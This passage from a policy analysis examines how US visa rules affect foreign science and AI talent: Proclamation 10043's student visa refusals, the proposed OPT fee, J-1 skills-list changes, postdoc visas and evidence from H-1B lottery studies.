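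The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas within four months of Proclamation 10043. Caixin Global (2021) cited Chinese state media reports of more than 500 refusals by July 2021. The best official figure, which Chodorow Law Offices takes from State Department statistics, is 1,964 refusals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. The department published the next year's statistics in a form that obscures the number. American consulates in China resumed student visas only in May 2021, but most students apply in the summer, so 1,964 may be close to a normal year's total.

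Counts of refusals leave out people who never applied because they expected to be refused. Zwetsloot and colleagues tried to estimate the size of both groups. They assumed that the government would mainly target eleven civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations it considers a security risk. Seven of the eleven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities supervised by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. From the universities' employment reports, they estimated that 2,847 of the 2019 graduates went straight to further study in America. After allowing for people who had a relevant employer or scholarship, or who had taken a job first, they estimated a total of 3,000 to 5,000 a year. That would be 16% to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and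 engineering each year.

The CSET team calls this a low-confidence estimate, and the 2,847 is less certain than it looks. Four of the eleven universities did not report how many graduates went to America, so the team assumed that 32% of those who went abroad did, the average for the other seven. Those four supply nearly half the total. One of them, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, supplies a quarter of it because it reported 2,264 graduates going abroad, more than twice as many as any other university on the list.

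The estimate for doctoral students has a firmer basis because the National Science Foundation surveys nearly everyone who earns an American doctorate. In 2017, about 10% of the Chinese graduates with a first degree from China had earned that degree at one of the eleven universities. The CSET team estimated that about 820 new doctoral students a year were affected, and concluded that roughly three quarters of all affected students were seeking master's degrees.

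Losing a tenth of Chinese doctoral students is serious for American laboratories, but the loss is too small to explain most of the fall in the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in America, from 56% in 2019 to about a quarter in 2025. The effect on AI was probably larger than a tenth, because Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and several other universities on the list are strong in computing. The rule may also have discouraged graduates of universities it doesn't cover, since nobody outside the government knows which those are.

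Estimates of the cost to research are much weaker. The PIE News, which covers international education, reports an estimate by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more open immigration. The group calculated that blocking 1,000 doctoral students a year costs $210 billion in the expected value of university patents over a decade, and nearly $1 billion in tuition. Even if this means 1,000 students in each of the ten years, the patent loss comes to $21 million per student. That is plausible only if universities leave the places empty or fill them with much less inventive people. The tuition figure is also doubtful for computing, where departments usually waive tuition.

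### Is a university a good test of risk?

The strongest argument for screening students at the start is that export controls can stop a machine or a file but are much less effective against what a doctoral student learns in five years of laboratory work, which the student can take to any later employer. According to the proclamation, the Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property. The Seven Sons universities are an obvious focus for screening because many of their graduates go to state-owned defence companies or the armed forces. In 2018, State Department officials told the Senate that they lacked the authority to refuse some applicants they considered risky.

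The objection is that the rule excludes people because of their institution. Many students choose these universities because they are among the best in China, and Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much a university's military work matters to an eighteen-year-old who enrols there. Lin could be refused without any evidence that she had done defence research or planned to, while an applicant from a laboratory that does military work at an unlisted university might get a visa. Widening the list would catch more of those applicants, but the State Department counts more than 150 Chinese universities with credentials for classified military research, including Tsinghua and Peking. A list that covered them all would exclude much of the Chinese talent that American departments most want.

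Individual security screening, which predates the proclamation, does sometimes work. The lawyer who writes for Chodorow Law Offices has seen it catch scientists who had hidden ties to the Chinese army. This is evidence that the risk is real and that officials can detect some of it by examining individual applicants.

The rule also covers only F and J visas, so a graduate who doesn't want to study can easily avoid it. Lin could not do a doctorate at MIT, but an American chip company could bring her in on an H-1B. The company's design team may give her more access to sensitive technology than a university that publishes most of its results.

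How much the United States loses by blocking these students depends on where they would have settled. About 83% of Chinese citizens who earn American science and engineering doctorates are still in the country about five years later. If that rate held for graduates of the eleven universities, blocking 100 of them would keep about 17 from taking American training home and would also lose about 83 researchers who would have stayed. Their stay rate could well be lower. But blocking them is worthwhile only if the harm the 17 could do outweighs the work of the 83, or if screening could not have told the two groups apart.

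### Threats and reversals since 2025

In March 2025 the State Department's *DOS Directive on Enhanced Screening and Social Media Vetting* (2025) told consular officers that "every visa decision is a national security decision" and instructed them to refuse any applicant who had not satisfied them on every requirement. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields" (Fortune, 2025). *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) adds that future applicants from China would face extra scrutiny.

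The number of students the proclamation threatened depended on which technologies counted as critical. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calculated that using the government's list of 18 critical technologies could extend the proclamation to nearly all of science and engineering, and to more than 100,000 students from mainland China and Hong Kong. That is at least twenty times as many as the CSET team expected it to block in a year.

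Within two weeks, after trade talks with Beijing, President Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August 2025 he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. The proclamation stayed in force throughout. A student choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua that summer had to guess which statement US policy would follow for the next five years.

On 10 June 2026 the Defense Department published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies", including Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. The list governs the department's purchasing, but Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that consular officers may treat work for a listed company as a tie to military-civil fusion. The department says it listed both companies as contributors to military-civil fusion because they are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information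 Technology, which regulates the internet industry. Alibaba is suing over its inclusion. If officers follow the list, a Tsinghua graduate could lose a place on an American doctoral programme because of a summer internship at Alibaba.

### What has happened to enrolment

The standard source is Open Doors, an annual count of international students by the Institute of International Education (IIE), which includes people on Optional Practical Training (OPT). *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026), written for the IIE, gives the figures by level. *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese business news site, gives the shares by subject, which were used to calculate the numbers in the last two rows.

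| Chinese students in the United States | 2025/26 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 254,458 | −4% |
| Graduate students | 114,043 | −5% |
| Undergraduates | 74,594 | −5% |
| On OPT | 61,545 | −1% |
| Mathematics and computing, all levels and OPT | about 59,300 | about −5.5% |
| Engineering, all levels and OPT | about 45,800 | about −3% |

Since 2012/13, the share of Chinese students in mathematics and computing has risen from 11.2% to 23.3%, while the share in business has fallen from 29% to 10.7%. Total Chinese enrolment was about 236,000 in 2012/13, so the number in mathematics and computing has more than doubled, even though total enrolment has fallen by almost a third since its peak in 2019/20.

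Chinese graduate enrolment is about 23,000 below its peak, and the proclamation may explain roughly 40% to 60% of that drop. If the CSET range is right, a quarter of those blocked would have spent five or six years on a doctorate and the rest about two on a master's degree, so between 9,000 and 14,000 students would be missing at any one time. This assumes that no other Chinese applicants took their places.

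The fall in undergraduate numbers makes that harder to believe. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, yet their number has halved from its peak, while the number of graduate students is down by 17%. Something else was clearly keeping Chinese students away, and it probably affected graduate students too. The comparison is imperfect, because most undergraduates pay their own way and are more sensitive to cost. A fairer test would use the same employment reports, from before and after 2020, to compare the eleven universities with Chinese universities of similar standing that are not on the Entity List. If only the eleven sent fewer graduates to America, the proclamation would be the most likely cause.

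Indian graduate enrolment fell from 177,900 to 116,600 in 2025/26, which accounts for more than nine tenths of the net fall in foreign graduate students. Most of the decline was in master's students. Doctoral numbers, which matter most for research, rose by 3% across all nationalities.

Enrolment looks worse this autumn. In a preliminary IIE survey of 809 institutions, total foreign enrolment was down 9% on the year before, and new and graduate enrolment were each down 15%. The graduate figure combines master's and doctoral students. The number of people on OPT also fell by 6%, which *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports was the first decline in five years. Most people use OPT after they finish a degree, so the smaller classes now enrolling are likely to reduce that number further whatever happens to the rules.

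### What longer work permission does

Foreign graduates of American universities usually start work in the US through Optional Practical Training (OPT). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours more skilled immigration, uses government records to show that 54% of F-1 graduates use OPT, including 67% of those with doctorates (*DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration*, 2026). In 2025/26, 335,785 people were on OPT, of whom more than half were Indian and 18% were Chinese.

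Before 2008 every graduate had twelve months of work authorization. That year the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added 17 months for graduates in listed science and engineering subjects, and in 2016 it raised the extension to 24. Because the H-1B lottery runs once a year, graduates in those subjects went from about one chance to enter it to two, and then three, while graduates in other subjects still had one.

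This gives researchers something close to an experiment, because they can compare listed and unlisted subjects before and after each change. If foreign graduates in the listed subjects stayed in greater numbers and those in the others did not, the extra months are a likely reason. The comparison has weaknesses, though. The 2008 extension arrived during a financial crisis that hit some occupations much harder than others. Students can also choose a subject because it is on the list, and universities have reclassified degrees, in economics for example, to get them onto it, which changes the mix of students in each group. The 2016 change is cleaner in some respects, but it added only seven months, and a presidential election followed within the year.

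Shen (2026), in a US Chamber of Commerce submission against the fee, cites two studies of the extension. One, from 2026, found that it increased the number of American students earning science and engineering degrees. The other associated it with more skilled workers, more new businesses and greater demand for highly skilled American labour. These results count against the claim that OPT workers simply displace Americans. The finding on degrees is plausible because foreign students' fees help pay for places on courses that Americans also attend, but an American could gain a place and still face more competition for a job after graduating. The Chamber chose these studies to support its case, and it represents employers who hire OPT workers.

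### The proposed fee

On 8 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed to charge $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for each later period. The school would have to pay before its international office could enter the recommendation a student needs to apply. Three years of OPT for a science graduate would therefore cost $100,000, and a company that then hired the same person on an H-1B could owe another $103,265 under a separate proposal.

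DHS gives fraud and the protection of American workers as its main reasons for the proposed fee. Its investigators found more than 10,000 OPT participants at "highly suspect employers", including newly formed companies and home addresses where hundreds of people supposedly worked. DHS expects schools to be more careful about whom they recommend if they have to pay the fee. A spokesperson quoted in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) called OPT "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor".

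The complaint about cheap labour is partly right. Foreign students are generally exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes for their first five calendar years in the country, which saves their employer 7.65% of their pay. The ordinary twelve months of OPT also has no minimum wage of its own, although the science extension requires pay in line with that of similar American workers. But the tax advantage mostly goes to employers of master's graduates, because the exemption has usually run out by the time a doctoral student in computing finishes. Ending the exemption would remove the subsidy directly, at no cost to universities.

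The suspect cases are about 3% of participants, and DHS has not established that all of them are fraudulent. The Institute for Progress argues that DHS could bar suspect employers instead of charging everyone. The institute also objects to the government's statement that only about 20% of foreign students use OPT, because that is a share of all foreign students, including those years away from graduating.

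Shen's legal objection is that Congress lets DHS recover the cost of handling applications, but the proposed fee would go to the Treasury and bears no relation to that cost. In June 2026 a judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B charge as a tax that only Congress could impose. DHS bases the fee on its power to set the time and conditions of a foreigner's stay, and a federal appeals court accepted in an earlier case that this power covers OPT. It may not cover a six-figure charge, though, and the H-1B ruling suggests that the government would have difficulty defending one.

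DHS wants a smaller OPT programme, but every scenario in its economic forecast leaves the number of science graduates on OPT unchanged and shrinks only other subjects. That is implausible given the size of the fee. About 195,000 people were in their first year of OPT in 2025/26, and at $70,000 each, schools would have owed more than $13 billion. Shen estimates that a university nets about $13,700 a year from a foreign master's student, so even a two-year degree earns it far less than the first payment. Schools would have to pass the cost on or stop recommending students for OPT.

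The Institute for Progress cites an economics paper that implies a fall in participation of between 23% and 99%, depending on who ends up paying the fee. In the institute's own survey, foreign students in eligible science subjects were 40% to 82% less likely to try to stay under fees of this kind, though people often overstate such reactions when they dislike a proposal. The institute also forecasts a loss of $362 billion a year in national output after ten years, but this is an average over several scenarios and depends on all the earlier guesses. A large fall in participation is very likely, but its size is uncertain.

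The losses would fall unevenly. A leading AI company might well reimburse a university $100,000 to get a doctoral graduate it wanted. A chip start-up, or a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher who would earn roughly $70,000 a year, could rarely do so. Master's graduates in ordinary engineering jobs, many of them Indian, would be the most exposed.

The public comment period closed on 9 November, and NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) lists no effective date. The fee was still a proposal on 4 December, according to 中国侨网's *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (2026), a People's Daily article. It may already be affecting decisions, because a student applying now for a two-year master's degree would graduate in 2029. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that 95% of institutions in the IIE's autumn survey thought students would probably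 look to other countries if OPT were limited. Universities have an interest in that answer, but they also deal with the applicants.

### Internships before graduation

The two DHS memos of August 2026 that restrict Curricular Practical Training to compulsory internships are already in effect. Mitropoulos and Richard advise universities to review their optional and elective placements (*DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs as additional H-1B changes loom*, 2026). Staff who improperly authorise placements risk consequences for themselves and the university.

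This is awkward for doctoral programmes in computing, where a summer at a company is common but seldom compulsory. A department could require an internship of everyone, including students who would rather stay in the laboratory. Otherwise, Lin could use some of her OPT before she graduates, though this would normally reduce the twelve months she has afterwards. Under the proposed fee, that summer would also trigger the first $70,000. Her later OPT and its extension would add at least $60,000, so her university, which had already paid her to study, would owe at least $130,000.

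## Postdoctoral posts and the visas behind them

Many scientists spend a few years after the doctorate as postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, on temporary contracts in an established researcher's laboratory. The post is mainly further training for Americans, but foreigners can also use it to enter or stay in the United States, because universities can get visas for people whom most companies could hire only by winning the H-1B lottery.

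Suppose Lin finishes her doctorate and a chip company offers her a job. The company would have to wait for the H-1B lottery in March, and if she were selected, her H-1B status would start in October at the earliest. A university that wanted her as a postdoc could petition at once, and while she worked there she could publish the papers she would need to file for a green card herself. She could also work part-time for the chip company on a second petition, without entering the lottery, as long as she kept the university job.

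The university might offer Lin a J-1 instead of an H-1B, because the J-1 needs no wage certificate from the Department of Labor. She would do better with the H-1B, because a J-1 holder is supposed to intend to go home, which makes applying for a green card risky.

The J-1 is probably more common among postdocs than the H-1B. *Data on H-1B Status for Faculty and Professionals*, from CUPA-HR, the association of university personnel departments, reports that 17% of the research scholars in its 2024–25 survey held H-1Bs, and estimates from this that about 11,000 postdocs nationally do. The true number is probably lower, because the survey category includes senior research scholars, who have had longer to obtain an H-1B. About 41,000 postdocs hold temporary visas, which leaves roughly 30,000 on J-1s or in their first years of work after an American degree.

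### The two-year rule and the skills list

Some J-1 holders cannot get an H-1B or a green card until they have spent two years in their home country. The rule does not bar them from an O-1, though they have to get it from a consulate abroad. It applies to people whose own government or the American government paid for the exchange, to foreign doctors who came for clinical training, and to anyone whose field and country appear together on the Exchange Visitor Skills List. The State Department uses the list to name countries that "clearly" require people with particular skills. Its fields include AI, computer science and computer hardware engineering.

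Chen, a hypothetical machine-learning researcher, earned his doctorate in Hangzhou and came to an American university on a J-1 visa in 2022. China was then on the US exchange visitor skills list. If the list covered his field for China, he could not have moved to a job at Google without first spending two years in China or getting a waiver. Applicants usually got the waiver with a letter from the Chinese government saying it did not object.

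On 9 December 2024 the State Department cut the list from 81 countries to 45. China, India, South Korea and Brazil all came off it, according to Harvard International Office's *Two-year Home Residency Country List Change* (2024). The fields stayed the same. What changed was the test for including a country, which State Department's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) bases on income per head, adjusted for local prices:

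- A country below $7,500 stays on the list.
- A country between $7,500 and $15,000 stays on only if it is small or has lost a significant share of its people to emigration.
- A country above $15,000 comes off.

China is well above the upper threshold. India, at about $10,000, falls in the middle band. India sends more migrants abroad than any other country, but the test uses the emigration rate, which is modest because India has 1.4 billion people.

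The revision was retroactive, so Chen could look for a company job that same day. Scholars whose visits the Chinese government had paid for still could not, and many Chinese visitors travel on state scholarships. A salary from a professor's federal research grant does not normally count as government funding under the rule. This matters because federal money is the main support for nearly half of all American postdocs.

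Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* puts the number of J-1 visitors in listed fields at about 40,000 a year. That figure covers every country on the old list, so the revision released fewer than 40,000 a year, and many of those would have gone home anyway. Its effect on stay rates will be hard to isolate because a new administration with a very different immigration policy took office six weeks later. A fair test would compare J-1 holders from countries removed from the list with those from countries that stayed on it.

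The State Department could also easily reverse the change. It intends to review the list every three years, which puts the next review in late 2027. Because it treats the list as a matter of foreign affairs, it can put a country back without first asking for public comment.

### How long a J-1 lasts

A J-1 research scholar has no fixed departure date and can stay until the programme ends, up to a maximum of five years under State Department rules. The scholar must then wait two years before starting another J-1 research post. This wait applies regardless of the skills list, and the scholar can spend it in the United States on a different visa.

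The four-year limit that a judge struck down in November would also have covered exchange visitors, so a postdoc on a five-year programme would have needed federal approval to finish it. The Presidents' Alliance, a group of university leaders that was one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Coalition Challenging Rule* (2026) that the judge found Homeland Security had not properly weighed the costs or considered improving its existing tracking database instead.

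Two other federal moves could still make the J-1 less dependable. In July 2026 the State Department proposed new grounds for ending a visitor's programme and stricter deadlines for extending one (Hindustan Times, *US to target Indian researchers, doctors and professors?*, 2026). In October the administration announced an investigation into J-1 fraud at Harvard (Gibson, *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, 2026). A university needs State Department approval as a sponsor to issue J-1 papers, so one that lost approval could not bring in postdocs on the visa.

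### Who holds the posts and what they earn

American universities employed a record 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in autumn 2024, and 58.3% of them held temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. Since 2020, the number of postdocs who were citizens or permanent residents had fallen by 2.5% while the number on temporary visas had risen by about 14%, so visa holders accounted for all of the growth.

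NCSES does not report which countries the postdocs come from. The nearest guide is the nationality of people who earn American doctorates on temporary visas. NCSES's *Top 40 countries or economies of origin of temporary visa holders* counts 18,819 of them in 2024, of whom 36% were Chinese, 14% Indian and 6% South Korean. This is a poor guide, because many postdocs come to America only after the doctorate. *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees*, also from NCSES, lists 24,512 postdocs with American doctorates and 21,647 with foreign ones. The universities could not say where the other 23,718 had earned theirs. For people in Chen's position, who trained entirely abroad, the postdoc is one of the main ways into American research.

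Postdocs are poorly paid. *STEM* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found median pay of about $62,200 for postdocs whom universities pay from grants. Full-time workers with doctorates earn a median of about $118,000. The postdoc figure comes from a sample of universities because no federal agency collects full pay data for these postdocs.

Computer science had only 1,042 postdocs in 2024, against 20,234 in biology and biomedicine, because most of its new PhDs go straight to companies that pay far more. The share of its postdocs on temporary visas is similar to that in most fields. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences postdoctoral appointee* table puts it at 62.1% for 2023.

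### Does the visa push people into the post?

If postdocs earn about half what they could with their qualifications, some foreign PhD holders may be taking the posts for the visa. They may also just like academic research, so a high share of foreign postdocs does not by itself show that they come for the visa. Three studies try to separate the two explanations.

*Permanent Visas and Temporary Jobs* (Lan 2012) uses a law that Congress passed in 1992, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, to give green cards to Chinese citizens who had been in the United States by April 1990. Arriving in time had little to do with a student's interest in academic work, so the law granted permanent residence almost at random. Lan found that permanent residence made new PhDs about a quarter less likely to take a postdoc. This is good evidence that visa status matters, but it covers the 1990s, before Congress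 exempted universities from the H-1B limit. The exemption gives temporary visa holders another reason to choose a university, so the effect could be larger today.

Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado (2019) tested the effect of the exemption in *Settling for Academia?* The annual limit on H-1Bs for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal 2004 and began to restrict hiring. Citizens of Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and Australia served as a comparison group because they had other work visas available. After the limit tightened, former international students from the rest of the world became more likely to work in academia, some of them outside the field they had studied. People drawn to academia by research would rarely leave their field, so these moves suggest that the visa influenced their choice. The comparison group is a weakness because it includes many Canadians and Mexicans, who may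 have responded differently to the job market of those years.

The third study, *Why Foreign STEM PhDs Are Unlikely to Work for US Technology Startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019), followed 2,324 American and foreign PhDs from American universities. Foreigners applied to start-ups and received offers from them as often as Americans did, but among those with an offer, foreigners were 56% less likely to end up working at a start-up. Differences in willingness to take risks or desire for higher pay did not explain the gap, but differences in visa sponsorship between start-ups and large firms explained part of it. Foreigners who began at a large firm and later got a green card tended to move to start-ups rather than to other large firms. This does not prove that green cards caused the moves, because people who want to join a start-up may work harder to get a green card. Still, the equal application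 and offer rates make it hard to argue that foreign PhDs simply prefer large firms.

This does not make the visa the main reason for taking a postdoc. The figures below, from NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*, cover people who earned US doctorates on temporary visas in 2024 and had already secured a post in the United States.

| Field of doctorate | People with a US post | Postdoc (%) | Industry (%) |
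|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 9,702 | 49 | 36 |
| Mathematics | 165 | 75 | 10 |
| Statistics | 293 | 32 | 46 |

Under the same visa rules in the same year, mathematicians were more than twice as likely as statisticians to take a postdoc. Companies hire many statisticians, and a field's job market evidently matters more than the visa.

There is little sign that visas push foreign computer science graduates of American universities into postdocs. Temporary visa holders earned 58% of American doctorates in the field in 2024, according to ITIF. If visas were forcing many of them into postdocs, they should make up well over 58% of the postdocs with American doctorates. Of the 987 computer science postdocs in 2023, 613 held temporary visas and at least 242 had foreign doctorates. If all 242 were on temporary visas, then so were 371 of the other 745, or about half. Some of the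 242 will have been Americans or permanent residents, which would raise that share somewhat, and some of the 745 had foreign doctorates that their universities didn't record, which would lower the share among the American-trained. Either way, visas seem more likely to affect which company these graduates join than whether they take a postdoc.

### The $100,000 fee at universities

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition. He mainly objected to companies replacing Americans with cheaper foreign staff, but in *Policy primer*, written for the American Institute of Physics, Milliken (2025) found no exception for universities and other cap-exempt employers. The charge was about one and a half times a typical postdoc's annual salary.

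A month later USCIS said that the fee applied only to people outside the country. A university could therefore move its own doctoral graduates from an F-1 to an H-1B without paying it. It could also bring in a postdoc from abroad on a J-1 and switch them to an H-1B after arrival. The skills-list revision nine months earlier had opened this second route to many Chinese and Indian researchers, whom the two-year rule would otherwise have barred from switching.

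Hiring professors from abroad was a bigger problem, because a J-1 holder can't be a candidate for a tenure-track post. A university that wanted to hire an assistant professor directly from Beijing or Zurich had to pay the H-1B fee, make a case for an O-1 or choose someone already in the United States. In CUPA-HR's survey, more than 70% of H-1B faculty were tenured or on the tenure track, and more than 10% of engineering faculty held the visa.

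The fee put comparatively few postdocs at risk. If 11,000 hold H-1Bs for about three years each, universities need about 3,700 new H-1B postdocs a year. Peak and O'Brien (2025) say in *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee rule* that about half of all new H-1B workers are already in the country. If the same is true of postdocs, the fee applied to fewer than 2,000 a year, and universities could have brought in most of those on J-1s.

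The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, sued over the federal H-1B fee alongside the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that its members would have to pay far more or hire fewer people. Some state governments restricted H-1B hiring further. In January 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's public universities to stop filing new H-1B petitions until the end of May 2027 unless a state agency gave permission. Unlike the federal fee, the freeze could stop a Texas university from keeping its own graduates on H-1Bs, because it had no exception for people already in the country.

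The fee is suspended after defeats in court, and Homeland Security proposed a replacement in August 2026 that would spare universities. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* guide explains that the new charge would apply only to cap-subject petitions. If Lin took a company job, both that charge and the proposed OPT fee could apply. Neither would apply if she went straight from her doctorate to a university on a J-1 or a cap-exempt H-1B.

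In *Closing America's Front Door*, O'Brien (2026) expects the proposed OPT fee to "essentially destroy" the programme. If it does, the pull towards academia that Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado measured would almost certainly grow, most of all for graduates with offers from small companies.

### Research cuts and Chinese offers

A university needs money for the post as well as a visa. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 54% and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by 10%, according to ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out*. NSF is the main funder of 3,913 postdocs and NIH of 19,413. If posts fell in proportion to budgets, about 2,100 would be lost at NSF and 1,900 at NIH, together about 6% of all postdocs. Congress rejected most of a similar NSF cut for 2026, so the full loss is unlikely. Computing would lose a larger share of its posts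 than the average field, because NSF pays for most federally supported computer science in universities.

Chinese universities are also competing for these people, with better-paid fellowships and, for the strongest, independent laboratories. China's national programme for young principal investigators usually expects about three years of research abroad, so a postdoc in the United States can be a step towards returning to China as well as a way to stay in America. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) argues that high H-1B fees are driving Indian and South Korean graduates towards China's new K visa. That is doubtful for graduates of American universities, because the 2025 fee did not apply to people who changed status inside the country, though it may have deterred people who were still abroad.

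The causes should affect different groups. Budget cuts remove posts for Americans and foreigners alike, mostly in laboratories that depend on the agencies concerned. The H-1B fee would reduce the hiring of professors from abroad but have little effect on postdocs. Better Chinese offers would draw away Chinese postdocs especially, including those paid from university funds that Washington had not cut. Tighter visa screening would reduce the number of new Chinese arrivals, whereas Chinese offers would also attract people already settled in American laboratories.

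NCSES records each postdoc's funding source and whether they hold a temporary visa, which is enough to separate the effect of budget cuts from other causes. Without nationalities, its data can't separate the effect of Chinese offers from that of American visa policy. Its latest count dates from autumn 2024, before the skills-list revision, the fee and the proposed cuts. The autumn 2025 count came only weeks after the fee began, so the first that could show a full year's effect is the autumn 2026 count. NCSES took until 2026 to publish the 2024 figures.

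## The H-1B lottery: what chance allocation shows about companies and innovation

Companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than those that do not. Bill Gates told Congress in 2008 that Microsoft added an average of four employees to support each H-1B worker it hired, as Borjas (2026) recounts in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*. But a company that is already expanding has more reason to look for staff abroad, so growth may lead to H-1B hiring rather than result from it.

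The lottery avoids this problem because chance alone decides which companies win. If the winners later have more staff, patents or funding than the losers, the visa is the likely reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) calls such studies the best available evidence on how H-1B decisions affect the companies that apply.

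The method works much better for small companies than for large ones. In the April 2007 lottery, each petition had a 52.6% chance. A company that filed one petition got either everything it wanted or nothing, while one that filed 1,000 would have won between about 495 and 557 of them 95% of the time, so luck made little difference to it. Most of the evidence from the lottery therefore comes from companies that asked for one or two people.

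### Comparing winners with losers

Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, studied the first two lotteries, for fiscal 2006 and 2007. In those years USCIS accepted petitions in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that came in on the day the total passed the limit. Companies could not plan around that day because nobody knew in advance when it would be. The economists matched government records of both winners and losers, about 2,750 companies with 7,243 petitions, to federal tax returns and patents. They measured luck as the number of visas a company won minus the number it could have expected. A company with four petitions and a 50% chance on each could expect to win two, so if it won three, it had one lucky visa.

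For each H-1B visa won in the lottery, a company employed about 1.5 fewer other workers than it would have otherwise. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from one, so the safest reading is that the H-1B worker took a job someone else would have filled. According to the Congressional Research Service, those displaced were mainly other foreign-born workers. Winning a visa did not measurably increase a company's patents over the following eight years. For companies with ten or fewer employees, the estimated increase was 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.42% fall to a 0.47% rise. There was weaker evidence that profits rose and pay per employee fell.

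The type of work may explain the lack of patents. Most petitions were for "systems analysis and programming", and the salaries were closest to those of support technicians and system administrators, well below those of software engineers.

Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, followed 1,866 start-ups, all of which had already raised outside money, through the H-1B lotteries for fiscal 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015, when chance decided every new visa for a company job. Over the next three years, 48.9% of the companies that won every visa they applied for raised more money, compared with 40.6% of those that won none. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of visas won was associated with 5.8% more patents, but not with more citations per patent. Companies that won a larger share were also somewhat more likely to go public or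 be sold for at least $25 million, but that result is only marginally significant.

Cheap labour could produce the same pattern, since a start-up that saves on wages looks better to investors. To test this, Dimmock and colleagues compared the salary each company offered with the official going wage for the job. The effect on funding was about five times as large among companies that offered relatively high pay as among the rest, where it was close to zero. This fits an explanation based on scarce skills much better than one based on wage savings.

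The weak point is how Dimmock and colleagues identified the losers. USCIS returned losing petitions unopened and kept no record of them, so the researchers estimated the number of petitions from the wage certificates that companies must first get from the Department of Labor. A start-up that got a certificate in March and ran out of money before April would count as a loser, although it never entered. This would make winning look more valuable than it was. Reassuringly, the companies' earlier funding, patents and salary offers did not predict who won, but that check would not catch a financial crisis in the last few weeks before the lottery.

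Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, faced the same gap in the records when they studied the April 2007 lottery, in which 123,480 petitions competed for 65,000 visas. They handled it more strictly, removing certificates for renewals and dropping companies with highly improbable results, such as no wins from seven apparent petitions. They then linked about 20,000 companies to Census Bureau data, which included each worker's birthplace and education for 13,500 of the companies.

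Each visa a company won added 0.83 workers to its total staff: 0.29 college-educated immigrants, 0.10 college-educated Americans and 0.44 people without a degree. The gain in college-educated immigrants was well below one per visa, probably because some companies that lost hired a different foreign graduate by another route, and some candidates at companies that won never took up the job. Companies that won every visa they sought were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business than those that won none.

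A few existing employees did worse. Young American graduates who had been at a winning company for three years or more ended up earning about 5% less than similar people at losing companies, and were more likely to leave. Recently hired young graduates, both American and foreign, earned 4% to 5% more.

USCIS has kept records of losing entries since 2020, so Mahajan and colleagues could repeat the analysis for that year without guessing who had lost. Winners again hired more foreign graduates, grew more and survived more often, and their employment of American graduates did not change significantly. The 2007 results are therefore unlikely to be due to the missing records.

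### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about jobs partly because they counted different staff. Doran and colleagues measured the effect on a company's other staff, while Mahajan and colleagues measured the effect on total staff, including the H-1B worker. Subtracting one from Mahajan and colleagues' 0.83 makes the two estimates comparable.

| | Doran and colleagues | Dimmock and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
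|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, by fiscal year | 2006, 2007 | 2008, 2009, 2014, 2015 | 2008, with a check on 2021 |
| Companies | about 2,750, all kinds | 1,866 funded start-ups | about 20,000, all kinds |
| Other staff per visa won | −1.5 | not measured | −0.17 |
| Patents | no gain | gain | not measured |

The gap between −1.5 and −0.17 is still wide, but both estimates are uncertain. The 95% range for Mahajan and colleagues runs from about −1.05 to +0.70. Doran and colleagues also analysed the April 2007 lottery, using a rougher stand-in for the losers. Their estimate of −0.75 falls inside that range, so the two teams' results for that lottery are compatible.

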